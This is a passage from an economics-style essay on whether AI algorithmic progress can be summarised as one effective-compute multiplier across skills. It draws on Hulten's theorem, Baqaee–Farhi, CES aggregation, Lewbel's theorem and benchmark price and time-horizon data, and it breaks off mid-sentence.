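### Two directions of matching

The fitted lines also show why the measured gain on a single skill can depend on whether the old method is scaled up or the new one is scaled down. Suppose an LSTM and a Transformer each use $10^{16}$ FLOP. Under the rounded formulas, a Transformer could match that LSTM with about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, a gain of about 7×. An LSTM would need about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to match that Transformer, a gain of about 15×.

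Both figures are horizontal distances between the same two lines, but at different levels of loss. Matching the LSTM means measuring the distance at the LSTM's loss, while matching the Transformer means measuring it at the Transformer's lower loss, where the lines are further apart. The two distances would be equal if the lines were parallel, but the lines diverge, so the result depends on which model's loss is used as the threshold.

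The difference grows with scale. At $10^{18}$ FLOP, the formulas give about 26× for matching the LSTM and about 91× for matching the Transformer. In the three-skill example, by contrast, the answers of 2× and 32× differed because the skills had unequal gains. Real systems could have both problems at once, so anyone who publishes a gain should specify which system is being matched and on which skills.

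### Skills the old method cannot reach

So far the old method could always catch up if it had enough compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones, provides evidence that this isn't always true. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tracked the share of unseen problems it solved. They found that the curve levelled off, and they modelled the pass rate $R$ as

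$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible improvement, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

Most of the changes tested affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. But one, using higher numerical precision in the network's final layer, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to these fits, no amount of further reinforcement learning with the old recipe would get the model to solve 55% of the problems.

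A simplified case shows the effect on the gain. Suppose both recipes start from a pass rate of zero and have $B = 1$ and the same $C_{\text{mid}}$. The compute needed to reach a pass rate of $R$ is then $R/(A - R)$ times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

| Pass rate | Old recipe, ceiling 0.52 | New recipe, ceiling 0.61 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.75× |
| 0.50 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5× |
| 0.519 | 519 | 5.7 | 91× |
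| 0.55 | never | 9.2 | no finite value |

The gain rises without limit as the threshold pass rate approaches the old method's ceiling, and above that ceiling it has no finite value. A very large measured gain may therefore mean only that the threshold was close to the ceiling. The gain between the same two recipes would be modest on an easier test.

A fitted ceiling is still an extrapolation, and it applies only to a fixed model and training data. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a higher ceiling. So whether the old recipe can reach 55% "at any compute" depends on whether its developer may spend the extra compute on a larger model or only on more reinforcement learning.

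A limited supply of data can also create a ceiling. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of about 670 million word-pieces of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute, in the form of larger models and repeated passes through the data. At the highest compute levels, no run on filtered text reached as low a loss as the raw text did, so there is no measured value for the compute that filtered text would need to match it.

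The largest training runs may still be far from this reversal. Mohri and colleagues predict that a raw collection of 240 trillion tokens might start to outperform filtered text at around $10^{30}$ FLOP, about ten thousand times the $10^{26}$ that Forethought mentions for current runs.

Some changes give a system an ability that its predecessor could not acquire. A model that accepts only text can't describe a photograph, no matter how much compute goes into training it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists tool use and the ability to handle images or sound among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency.

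Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can substitute for more compute only up to roughly the larger model's level of performance. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, a gain of more than 30×. But if the best existing model used $10^{25}$ FLOP, distilling it into another model with the same compute wouldn't produce the abilities of a model trained without distillation using $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The 30× figure also excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

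If a skill has no finite gain, any ordinary or geometric average that gives it weight is infinite. Giving it zero weight makes the index finite but ignores the new ability. Suppose the new system in the three-skill example could also describe photographs, which no old-method system could do. No amount of compute would let the old method match it on all four skills. The new method would still need 50 units of compute to match an old system trained with 100, so the saving from using the new method to match the old system would remain 2×.

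## How large the error is when gains differ

When the gains are finite but unequal, an index that does not meet the exact conditions may still be close enough to use. Whether it is depends mainly on how far apart the gains are and how easily one skill makes up for another.

Small gains cause little trouble. Suppose an outcome $Y$ depends smoothly on effective compute for each skill, $E_i$. The elasticity $\lambda_i$ is the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $E_i$ rises by 1% and nothing else changes. For small changes,

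$$d\log Y = \sum_i \lambda_i\, d\log E_i,$$

so the proportional change in the outcome is a weighted sum of the proportional changes in the skills. If the elasticities don't sum to one, dividing each by their total gives the weights for the equivalent multiplier, the equal gain in all skills that would have had the same effect.

In the earlier example $E_1 + \sqrt{E_2}$, starting from $(1, 1)$, the elasticities are 1/2 and 1/4, so gains of 2% and 4% raise the outcome by 2%. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the equivalent multiplier is about 1.027, or a 2.7% gain in both skills. For gains of 2× and 4×, the same weights give an equivalent multiplier of 2.52×, while the exact value is 2.44×.

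The choice of averaging formula hardly matters when gains are small. With equal weights, gains of 2% and 4% have an arithmetic average of 3.000%, a geometric average of 2.995% and a harmonic average of 2.990%. People who disagree about an index of small gains must therefore be disagreeing about the weights.

### Hulten's theorem

In a market economy, sales figures can supply the weights. Hulten, in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978), proved that

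$$d\log \text{TFP} = \sum_i \frac{p_i y_i}{\text{GDP}}\; d\log A_i.$$

TFP is total factor productivity, the economy's output relative to the labour and other basic inputs it uses. $A_i$ is the productivity of industry $i$, and $p_i y_i$ is the value of its sales.

Suppose steelmakers become 1% more productive. With the same workers and materials they make 1% more steel, which is worth 1% of their sales at current prices. Some workers may then move to other industries. But in an efficient economy they were already where they were most valuable, so moving a few adds almost nothing to output. Economists call this reasoning the envelope theorem.

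The weights can sum to more than one. If carmakers sell cars worth 100 to consumers and buy steel worth 40 to make them, GDP is 100 but total sales are 140. A 1% productivity gain in both industries raises GDP by 1.4%, because carmakers get more steel and also make better use of it.

The proof requires competitive markets, constant returns to scale, smooth production functions and a fixed supply of basic inputs. It also requires either a single consumer or homothetic preferences, so that the distribution of income doesn't affect demand. Hulten's first proof assumes that each industry makes its product separately, which would exclude a training run that produces many skills at once, but his second proof drops this assumption.

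The bigger obstacle for AI is the lack of suitable prices. If providers sold coding and translation separately in competitive markets, the revenue from each would show how much weight it should get in the index. A single subscription price covering every skill doesn't show this. Market power is a further problem, because a price above cost no longer measures what the rest of the economy gives up for another unit of the service.

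A firm's own spending may be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm minimises its costs and has constant returns to scale, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input. Even if the firm chooses badly, its spending shares reflect what it believes about the value of each input. A firm that spends 70% of its AI budget on coding and 30% on translation is in effect giving them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but these weights apply only to small changes from its present position.

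### Why the weights move

Walmart and electricity producers each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so Hulten's formula gives their productivity the same weight. Yet a large fall in electricity production would surely do more damage than an equally large fall at Walmart. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) uses this comparison to show the formula's limits. The weights are correct for a small change, but they can shift as the change grows.

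Their second-order result measures how fast this happens:

$$\frac{d^2\log Y}{d(\log A_i)^2} = \frac{d\lambda_i}{d\log A_i}.$$

On a graph of $\log Y$ against $\log A_i$, the weight $\lambda_i$ is the slope, so the curve bends as much as the weight changes. If the weight stays constant, the graph is a straight line and Hulten's formula is exact even for large changes. This happens when output is a weighted geometric average, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function.

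When goods are complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for less of another, an industry's weight falls as its productivity rises. Hulten's formula then overestimates the benefit of a large improvement and underestimates the damage from a large setback. When goods are close substitutes, both errors reverse.

Baqaee and Farhi found that counting the rise in crude oil's share of sales during the 1970s almost tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks, from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. They also calculate that total US productivity grew 20 percentage points less between 1948 and 2014 because industries with slow productivity growth gained weight in the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A similar drag would affect AI if coding kept improving while work that also needed slower-improving skills became the main constraint.

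Whether skills are complements depends partly on how finely we divide them. Baqaee and Farhi report that broad sectors of the economy are mostly complements, while competing firms within a sector are mostly substitutes. By analogy, coding and legal drafting might be complements in a company's work even if two programming languages are substitutes. But we can't infer the elasticity for AI skills from estimates for industries.

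A skill's weight and its immediate substitutes may not be enough to predict the curvature. In one of Baqaee and Farhi's examples, industries combine energy with labour. Suppose energy sales are 10% of GDP, the elasticity of substitution between energy and labour is 0.5, and the elasticity between consumer goods is 2. If every industry uses energy equally, their formula gives a second derivative of −0.045, so energy's weight falls as it becomes more productive. But if only a quarter of industries use energy, each four times as intensively, the second derivative is zero. Consumers can then respond to more expensive energy by buying goods made without it, which offsets the difficulty of replacing energy within an industry. A skill that almost every task needs, such as understanding instructions, may resemble energy in the first case.

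### An approximation for large gains

We can put a number on the error if the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is the same for every pair of skills. The index then has the constant-elasticity form from the discussion of separability. Writing $\rho$ for its exponent, the equivalent multiplier is

$$I = \Big(\sum_i w_i g_i^{\,\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of skill $i$ before the improvement. An elasticity of 1 gives the weighted geometric average. Complements have $\sigma < 1$ and a negative $\rho$.

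To see how unequal gains affect this index, let $x_i = \log g_i$ and let $\bar{x}$ be the weighted mean of the $x_i$. If the $x_i$ are small, expanding the exponentials gives

$$\sum_i w_i e^{\rho x_i} \approx 1 + \rho\bar{x} + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_i w_i x_i^2.$$

Taking the logarithm, keeping terms up to the square and dividing by $\rho$ gives

$$\log I \approx \bar{x} + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_w(x),$$

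where $\mathrm{Var}_w(x)$ is the weighted variance of the logarithms of the gains. The first term alone gives the geometric average. The second subtracts a penalty for unequal gains when skills are complements and adds a bonus when they are substitutes. Multiplying every gain by the same factor leaves the variance unchanged, so the approximation depends on the ratios between gains and still works if all of them are large.

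If one skill with weight $\lambda$ improves by $x$ and the others don't improve, the variance of the gains is $\lambda(1-\lambda)x^2$. Baqaee and Farhi's second-order term for this case also contains $\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This product is largest when the skill has half the total weight. It is small when the skill has so little weight that it hardly affects the outcome, or so much that it almost determines it.

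Suppose two skills have equal weights and $\rho = -1$, so $\sigma = 0.5$. Gains of 3× and 5× have a geometric average of 3.87×. The variance of their natural logarithms is about 0.065, so the penalty multiplies the average by $e^{-0.033}$, or about 0.968. The result is 3.75×, which matches the exact index to two decimal places.

For gains of 2× and 128×, the geometric average is 16× and the variance of their natural logs is about 4.32. The exact index is 3.94×, but the formula gives 1.84×, which is below the smaller gain and so can't be an average of the two.

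The approximation's penalty grows with the square of the gap between the logarithms of the two gains, while the true penalty eventually grows only in proportion to the gap. With two equally weighted skills and $\rho = -1$, the approximation is about 10% too low when one gain is ten times the other, and it falls below the smaller gain once the ratio exceeds about 55. The approximation has therefore failed if its result lies outside the range of the gains, but it can also be badly wrong within that range.

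### Updating the weights

A safer approximation uses the average of each skill's weight before and after the improvement. The weight of the faster-improving skill falls from 50% to 37.5% when the skills improve 3× and 5×, and to about 1.5% when they improve 2× and 128×. The table compares the methods, with equal starting weights and $\rho = -1$ throughout.

| Gains | Starting weights only | Average of old and new weights | Variance formula | Exact index |
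|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×, 5× | 3.87× | 3.75× | 3.75× | 3.75× |
| 2×, 4×, 32× | 6.35× | 4.21× | 3.17× | 3.84× |
| 2×, 128× | 16.00× | 5.84× | 1.84× | 3.94× |

Averaging the starting and ending weights keeps the result within the range of the gains, but still overestimates the gain in the last row by almost half. The weight falls quickly at first and then slowly, so the average of its two endpoints is higher than its average over the whole decline.

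More frequent measurements would reduce the error. Suppose the gains of 2× and 128× came in seven equal proportional steps, one a year. Combining each year's gains using the average of that year's opening and closing weights, then multiplying the seven annual results, gives 3.97×, less than 1% above the exact answer. Keeping the original weights for all seven years would give 16×. But updating the weights each year requires new evidence about them, which repeating the tests of skill performance wouldn't provide.

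### Moving compute between skills

The exact formula applies when each skill's effective compute is fixed after training. A user dividing inference compute between tasks can do better, because they can move compute from a skill that has gained a lot to one that has gained little. Baqaee and Farhi solve the same problem for workers who either can't leave their industry or can move freely. The exponent is $(\sigma - 1)/\sigma$ if resources can't move, as above, and $\sigma - 1$ if they can move freely.

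For gains of 2× in translation and 32× in coding, with an equal initial split of compute, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute stays where it is | Compute moves freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.0× | 3.8× |
| 0.5 | 3.8× | 5.1× |
| 1 | 8.0× | 8.0× |
| 2 | 12.5× | 17.0× |

The top row shows the user with fixed needs from the earlier example, who wanted one coding task for every five translations. If this user kept spending half the compute on each skill, translations would only double and much of the extra coding would be useless. Moving compute into translation raises the gain to 3.8×. For a user with an elasticity of 1, an equal split is still best after the improvement, so being able to move compute makes no difference.

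The table also shows that the same gains and weights can produce an index from 2× to 17×, depending on an elasticity that nobody has measured. A forecaster who publishes a geometric average implicitly assumes an elasticity of 1.

### When one component is a bottleneck

Complementary components can make even an enormous gain almost worthless. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two sub-algorithms that are both necessary for training a model and whose compute costs add up. They define algorithmic efficiency $A$ as the inverse of the compute needed for a given level of capability, so the total cost is

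$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

If $A_1 = A_2 = 2$, each component needs half a unit of compute and $A = 1$. Raising $A_2$ tenfold cuts the compute the second component needs from 0.5 to 0.05. Total compute falls from 1 to 0.55, so $A$ rises by a factor of about 1.8. If both components improve tenfold, total compute falls to 0.1 and $A$ rises tenfold.

The elasticity of $A$ with respect to $A_2$ is $A_1/(A_1 + A_2)$. It starts at 1/2 and drops to 1/11 after the first tenfold gain in $A_2$. A second tenfold gain therefore raises $A$ by only 9%. The total gain in $A$ can't exceed 2×, however large $A_2$ becomes, because the first component still requires half a unit.

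These components are parts of a training method, and their costs add because the method has to run both. Skills such as coding and translation share one training run, so their training costs don't add in this way. Their inference costs do, and there the formula has the same form as the harmonic average for a user with fixed needs.

An index of component gains would need to specify how the components fit together. If two components each account for half of a method's cost, cutting the cost of either one tenfold improves the whole method by 1.8×. Multiplying the two gains gives 3.3×, but making both changes gives 10×. Multiplying underestimates the combined gain in this example, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that it overestimated the combined gain from changes to the Transformer.

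### Relative gains that vary at random

The errors so far arise in individual cases. If they don't change systematically as AI improves, an index might still predict outcomes well on average. Economists have a theorem of this kind for prices. *The Generalized Composite Commodity Theorem and Food Demand Estimation* (Reed, Levedahl and Hallahan, 2004) explains that tests always reject Hicks's requirement that relative prices stay fixed. Tests often reject weak separability too. *Aggregation without Separability* (Lewbel, 1996) therefore provides a weaker condition that lets relative prices vary.

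Write the price of good $i$ as

$$\log p_i = \log P + u_i,$$

where $P$ is the price index for its group and $u_i$ is the logarithm of the good's price relative to that index. Hicks's theorem requires every $u_i$ to be constant. Lewbel's generalized composite-commodity theorem allows the $u_i$ to change, but their joint distribution must be independent of the group's price index. It must also be independent of the price indices of all other groups and of consumers' income.

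To see why this is enough, suppose a consumer with income $M$ would spend a share $W^*$ of it on the group, given the price of every good. With other groups' prices held fixed to keep the notation short, the average share at a given group price is

$$W(P, M) = \int W^*(P e^{u_1}, \dots, P e^{u_n}, M)\, dF(u),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of relative prices. Because $F$ doesn't change when $P$ or $M$ changes, $W$ is a stable function of those two numbers. If expensive periods also tended to be periods in which meat was dear relative to bread, $F$ would change with $P$, and we couldn't separate the effect of higher prices from the effect of dearer meat.

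The theorem also assumes that the consumer's demand for individual goods is consistent with rational choice, apart from errors that average zero at any given prices and income. The resulting group demands satisfy the budget constraint and don't change when all prices and income rise in the same proportion. They also satisfy a third condition of rational choice, the symmetry of substitution effects, either exactly or approximately. Lewbel shows that the theorem can be used with several standard models of demand and with all homothetic preferences.

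A group can satisfy Lewbel's condition without being separable. Reed and colleagues point out that errors in predicting spending on the group are unrelated to relative prices within it under separability, but generally related to them under Lewbel's theorem, because those prices still affect spending and the index leaves them out. The theorem guarantees only that the index captures the average response.

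### Testing the independence condition

Full independence is difficult or impossible to test because it rules out any relationship between relative prices and group prices, at any time lag. Economists usually test for a linear relationship instead. Even that is tricky because many prices wander without returning to a fixed level, and two unrelated series that do this often look correlated.

Reed and colleagues address this by regressing each wandering relative price on the group price indices and income together. If the regression captures a real long-run relationship, its errors should stay near a stable level. If the errors wander too, the apparent relationship is spurious, and they treat the relative price as independent. They designed the test for a proposal to combine 19 foods eaten at home into five groups, including meat, dairy products, and fruit and vegetables.

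The test treats the grouping as valid unless the data show otherwise. A grouping can therefore pass because there are too few data to detect a relationship, or because the relationship isn't linear. A pass supports Lewbel's condition but doesn't prove it.

Applied work suggests that Lewbel's condition can justify moderately broad groups. *Aggregation without Separability*, a study of farm output that shares its title with Lewbel's paper, tested categories of US and Mexican products for which earlier tests had rejected homothetic separability. It supported combining all US outputs into as few as four categories and all Mexican outputs into as few as five. Neither Lewbel's condition nor homothetic separability supported a single category in either country. A single index might still exist, since both conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

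### The equivalent condition for AI

For a user who divides inference compute between tasks, Lewbel's theorem applies directly, with compute per task in place of the price. Training gains need a separate version because skills from one run have no prices. Each gain can be written as $g_i = G e^{u_i}$, where $G$ is an index of the general gain and $u_i$ measures how far skill $i$ is ahead or behind. If the distribution of the $u_i$ is independent of $G$, of physical compute and of other inputs such as staff, the average outcome is a stable function of $G$ and those inputs. Coding can lead in one system and translation in another, as long as the distribution of these leads doesn't change as AI improves.

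Suppose one skill always gains $2G$ and the other $G/2$, and a coin toss decides which is ahead. With equal weights and $\rho = -1$, the exact index is always $0.8G$. Using $G$ instead overestimates the level by 25% but gives the correct growth rate, because the percentage error is the same at every stage.

The result is less useful for predicting a single system. If coding has 90% of the weight, the index is about $1.54G$ when coding is ahead and $0.54G$ when translation is ahead. The average is still a fixed multiple of $G$, about 1.04, but the index is almost three times as large for one system as for the other.

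The condition fails if the same skill consistently improves faster. In the earlier example, with gains of $G^{0.5}$ on translation and $G^{1.5}$ on coding, the gap between the skills widens as $G$ rises. With equal weights and $\rho = -1$, the exact index is 7.5× when $G = 16$ and 31.9× when $G = 256$, so it rises only 4.2-fold while $G$ rises 16-fold. A forecaster using $G$ would overestimate the gain about twofold at the first point and eightfold at the second.

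Physical compute can cause the same failure if better algorithms improve coding more in large training runs and translation more in small ones. Staffing can also cause it if firms with many engineers choose systems that are unusually good at coding.

A linear test could miss another kind of failure. Suppose coding and translation are equally likely to pull ahead each year, and these leads accumulate. Neither skill is ahead on average, however large $G$ becomes, so a regression of relative gains on $G$ may find no trend. But the typical gap still grows over time, and if the skills are complementary, so does the penalty for unequal gains. Researchers would need to check whether the spread of relative gains rises with $G$, as well as whether any one skill tends to lead.

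## Whether measured AI gains are equal across skills

How much these errors matter depends on how unequal real gains have been. Published rates of progress for coding, mathematics, science questions and other skills often differ several-fold. But most of these rates measure how fast prices fall or how fast the tasks AI can manage get longer, and neither is a per-skill gain. An experiment could measure the gains directly, and its design shows what the published rates lack.

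### An experiment to compare the gains

Researchers would choose two complete training methods, such as the best public ones from 2022 and 2025, each with its own network design and data. They would train several models with each method at each of four or five compute budgets, then test every model on every skill. The older models' scores give a curve for each skill, which we can use to find the gain $g_i(C)$ of a new model trained with compute $C$.

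Measuring a 30× gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP without extrapolating requires training an old-method model with $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, because the old method needs 30 times as much compute to match the new one. Comparisons between skills must also use the same compute budget $C$, because gains can change with scale.

If gains are measured as equivalent increases in compute, they will be much noisier for some skills than for others, even if all the tests are equally accurate. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 5 points to a coding score but only 1 point to a general-knowledge score. A 2-point error then changes the measured coding gain by a factor of about 1.3 and the general-knowledge gain by a factor of 4.

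Suppose the experiment finds a gain of 4× in translation, with a 95% confidence interval of 2× to 8×, and 8× in coding, with an interval of 4× to 16×. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the gains are equal. For that, we need an interval for the ratio of the coding gain to the translation gain, which is estimated at 2. If the two errors are independent, this interval runs from about 0.75 to 5.3. It includes 1, so the gains could be equal. But both gains are measured on the same training runs, and a badly chosen learning rate might lower every score from one run. Shared errors like this cancel in the ratio. If the errors in the logarithms of the gains had a correlation of 0.9, the interval would shrink to about 1.5 to 2.7, and the gain in coding would be clearly larger.

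Evidence of equality is harder to get than evidence of a difference. If the interval for the ratio of two gains is 0.3 to 3, it includes 1 but also threefold differences in either direction. To show that the gains are equal within 25%, researchers need an interval entirely between 0.8 and 1.25. They would also need to repeat the experiment with methods from several successive years to find out whether the same skill gains more each time.

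Published estimates fall far short of this. The newsletter post in which Epoch AI gives its best guess of tenfold yearly progress also collects estimates for pretraining, which range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. All of them come from comparing existing models, which requires knowing each model's training compute, often kept secret, and making assumptions about how developers differ. An earlier paper by the same writer assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date, and the post reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

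One comparison in the post does match training compute. The open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The post infers a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison, which covers only one skill. The controlled experiments with LSTMs and Transformers are similarly limited because they measured only the error in predicting web text.

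In an earlier attempt to put many techniques on one scale, Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results for five kinds of improvement that developers make after the main training: tool use, prompting, software that organises a model's work, selection among several answers, and generation of new training data. Most of the techniques improved results on the relevant benchmarks by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. But different techniques helped with different tasks. If one technique gains 5× on one task and another gains 20× on a different task, we still don't know how much either would gain across both tasks.

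### Falling prices on different benchmarks

Prices are easier to find than training compute, so they allow comparisons across more skills. In 2025 Epoch AI studied what providers charged for language models that reached given scores on six benchmarks. For each score, such as GPT-4's, it picked out every model that was cheaper than all earlier models that had reached it, and fitted a constant percentage decline to those prices. Prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50×.

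We can use Epoch AI's fitted prices to compare benchmarks at similar thresholds. The table shows the yearly fall in price for five of the six benchmarks. It has gaps because Epoch AI used only thresholds at which a model had set a new record, and required at least four prices for each trend.

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | GPT-4 Turbo's score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 16× | 36× | no trend |
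| HumanEval (short coding tasks) | 37× | no trend | no trend |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 42× | 46× | 850× |
| MATH level 5 (advanced mathematics problems) | 73× | 160× | 700× |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes between two answers) | 76× | 250× | 180× |

At GPT-4's level, the fastest decline is almost five times the slowest. General knowledge has the slowest decline at both thresholds where it appears, which might mean it gained less than mathematics. But the ranking of the other skills changes with the threshold. Science questions have a slower decline than mathematics and Chatbot Arena at the first two thresholds, but the fastest at GPT-4o's. The decline for science questions is 20 times as fast at GPT-4o's level as at GPT-4's, a bigger difference than any between skills at one threshold.

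The 850× figure is based on only four models, all released within seven months of 2024. When Epoch AI removed all data from before 2024, the median rate rose from 50× to 200× a year, so a skill can appear to have gained faster just because its thresholds were reached later.

Epoch AI measured the price per token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, so Epoch AI left out models that do this. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the cost of running a whole benchmark, which allows it to include reasoning models. Its prices run from April 2024 to November 2025.

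They regressed the logarithm of this cost on the benchmark score and the date to estimate how fast the cost of a given score fell. Their main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. They also estimated separate rates for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them.

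| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6× | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7× | 1.9 to 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7× | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | |

Among all models, the cost of mathematics fell about twice as fast as the cost of science questions. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.7 to 6.7, so the difference could be due to chance. The software estimate comes from only 13 prices, and its interval includes rising costs.

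The open-weight rates for science and mathematics look almost identical, but this is weak evidence for a common gain. Under the same assumption about errors, either rate could be about three times the other, and a threefold difference that lasted three years would leave one skill 27 times further ahead. The rates are also less similar when the regression includes all open-weight models, even those that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price. They are then 1.2× for science and 2.7× for mathematics.

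As in Epoch AI's data, how fast prices fall depends more on the level of performance than on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest range of scores and by a factor of 31 in the highest.

### Prices and training gains

Prices can fall because of better algorithms, better hardware or smaller profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues divide their open-weight rates by about 1.4 to remove the yearly improvement in hardware. This leaves about 3.2× for science and 3.3× for mathematics, which they interpret as algorithmic progress in running models.

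Adjusting for cheaper hardware doesn't affect comparisons between skills, because hardware that halves the cost of every task leaves the ratio between the gains in two skills unchanged. Prices might therefore be better for comparing skills than for measuring the size of any one gain. Profit margins cancel out less reliably, because the cheapest model that reaches a mathematics threshold may come from a different provider than the cheapest one that reaches a coding threshold.

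Even with these effects removed, prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, and a developer can reduce that by using more compute in training. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one that has a third as many parameters and trains it on six times as much text. Training takes about twice as much compute, but producing each token takes a third as much. If the new model does equally well on a test, its price might be a third of the old model's, even though it took more compute to train.

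The amount of text a model writes when it answers also differs between skills. Gundlach and colleagues compared the growth of test scores with and without an adjustment for the cost of running the test. The adjustment cut the rate of progress by almost half on science questions, but by only about 15% on Mock AIME. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved mathematics and software work without directly making models more expensive to run. If so, the same change in training methods improved these skills more than it improved performance on science questions.

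### Longer tasks in different domains

Another way to compare skills is by how long the tasks take people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates this horizon on nine existing benchmarks and on data from Tesla's self-driving software.

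Time horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and coding were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons on benchmarks for operating a computer or browsing websites were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's software doubled only about every 20 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a later summary, still describes similar exponential trends from different starting points.

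Uneven abilities at one date are not evidence against a common gain across skills. If coding and computer use both gain 4×, both shift by the same factor in compute, even if computer use started with a much shorter horizon. Growth rates are more relevant, and they differ a lot even within METR's fastest group. Doubling every 2 months gives 64× growth in a year, compared with 4× for doubling every 6 months.

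These multiples describe task length, so we need to know how task length responds to compute. Suppose the horizon on skill $i$ is

$$H_i = A_i\,(g_i C)^{e_i},$$

where $A_i$ is a constant and $e_i$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If effective compute on mathematics and on driving both grow 16-fold in a year, but $e_i$ is 1 for mathematics and 0.15 for driving, the mathematics horizon will double every 3 months and the driving horizon every 20 months. These are about the doubling times METR found for Mock AIME and for Tesla, so even a gap this large doesn't prove that the gains differ. Equal growth in horizons could likewise hide unequal gains.

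We can roughly estimate $e_i$ for software tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits one relation between training compute and overall capability, and another between capability and time horizon. Together they imply an exponent of about 0.6, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by about half. METR's comparison plots horizons against release dates, so we can't use it to estimate the exponents for its other domains. It also doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of growth in physical compute, and that growth may have been different for Tesla's software than for language models.

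The horizon estimates are noisy. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own software tasks. When METR made the same assumption for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems for which it had more detailed results, the estimated trend was too steep. Length hardly affected success on video questions, so METR left video out of the main comparison.

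### Rates from 2× to 400× on a single scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closer to the quantity we want because it uses training compute. It combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each model. In a check on its main results, it groups models into capability ranges 0.3 units wide, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within each range, it takes the first model whose training compute is known and each later model that used less compute than any before it. The trend through these models gives a yearly reduction in compute, which varies between ranges from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

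Much of the spread looks like noise. The range from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300× a year and the range from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10×, although the two ranges overlap by two-thirds. Each range contains only 6 to 12 models, and the trend uses only those that set a new low in compute.

The ranges are 0.3 units wide, which adds a further error. By the paper's central estimate of how capability rises with compute, a gain of 0.3 units takes about six times as much compute. A model at the bottom of a range therefore needs only about a sixth as much compute as one at the top, even with the same method. If the first model were near the top and a later one near the bottom, the calculation would show a sixfold gain that no new method had produced. If the two models were half a year apart, the result would be a false rate of 36× a year.

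Short intervals can also exaggerate real differences. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a reduction of about 244 million times in a year. The paper gives this example as a warning and calls the whole method quite unreliable.

Some of the spread may still be real, because the gain from a method can depend on the performance threshold. For example, a new way of preparing data might help models reach GPT-4's level without helping them reach GPT-5's. But the ranges also cover different periods, so faster progress at one level could reflect faster progress in those years. Every range uses the same combined capability number, so the spread doesn't measure a difference between coding and mathematics.

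The paper's main method measures how capability rises with compute within a family of models that share a training recipe, then attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is a gain of 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. The estimate is 4× to 5× when the reference family is the first or second generation of Meta's LLaMA models, and 20× when it is LLaMA 3.1. An index for a single skill would have the same uncertainty and be based on less data.

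### What correlated test scores show

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and this is the best argument for a common gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts a model's score on benchmark $b$ as

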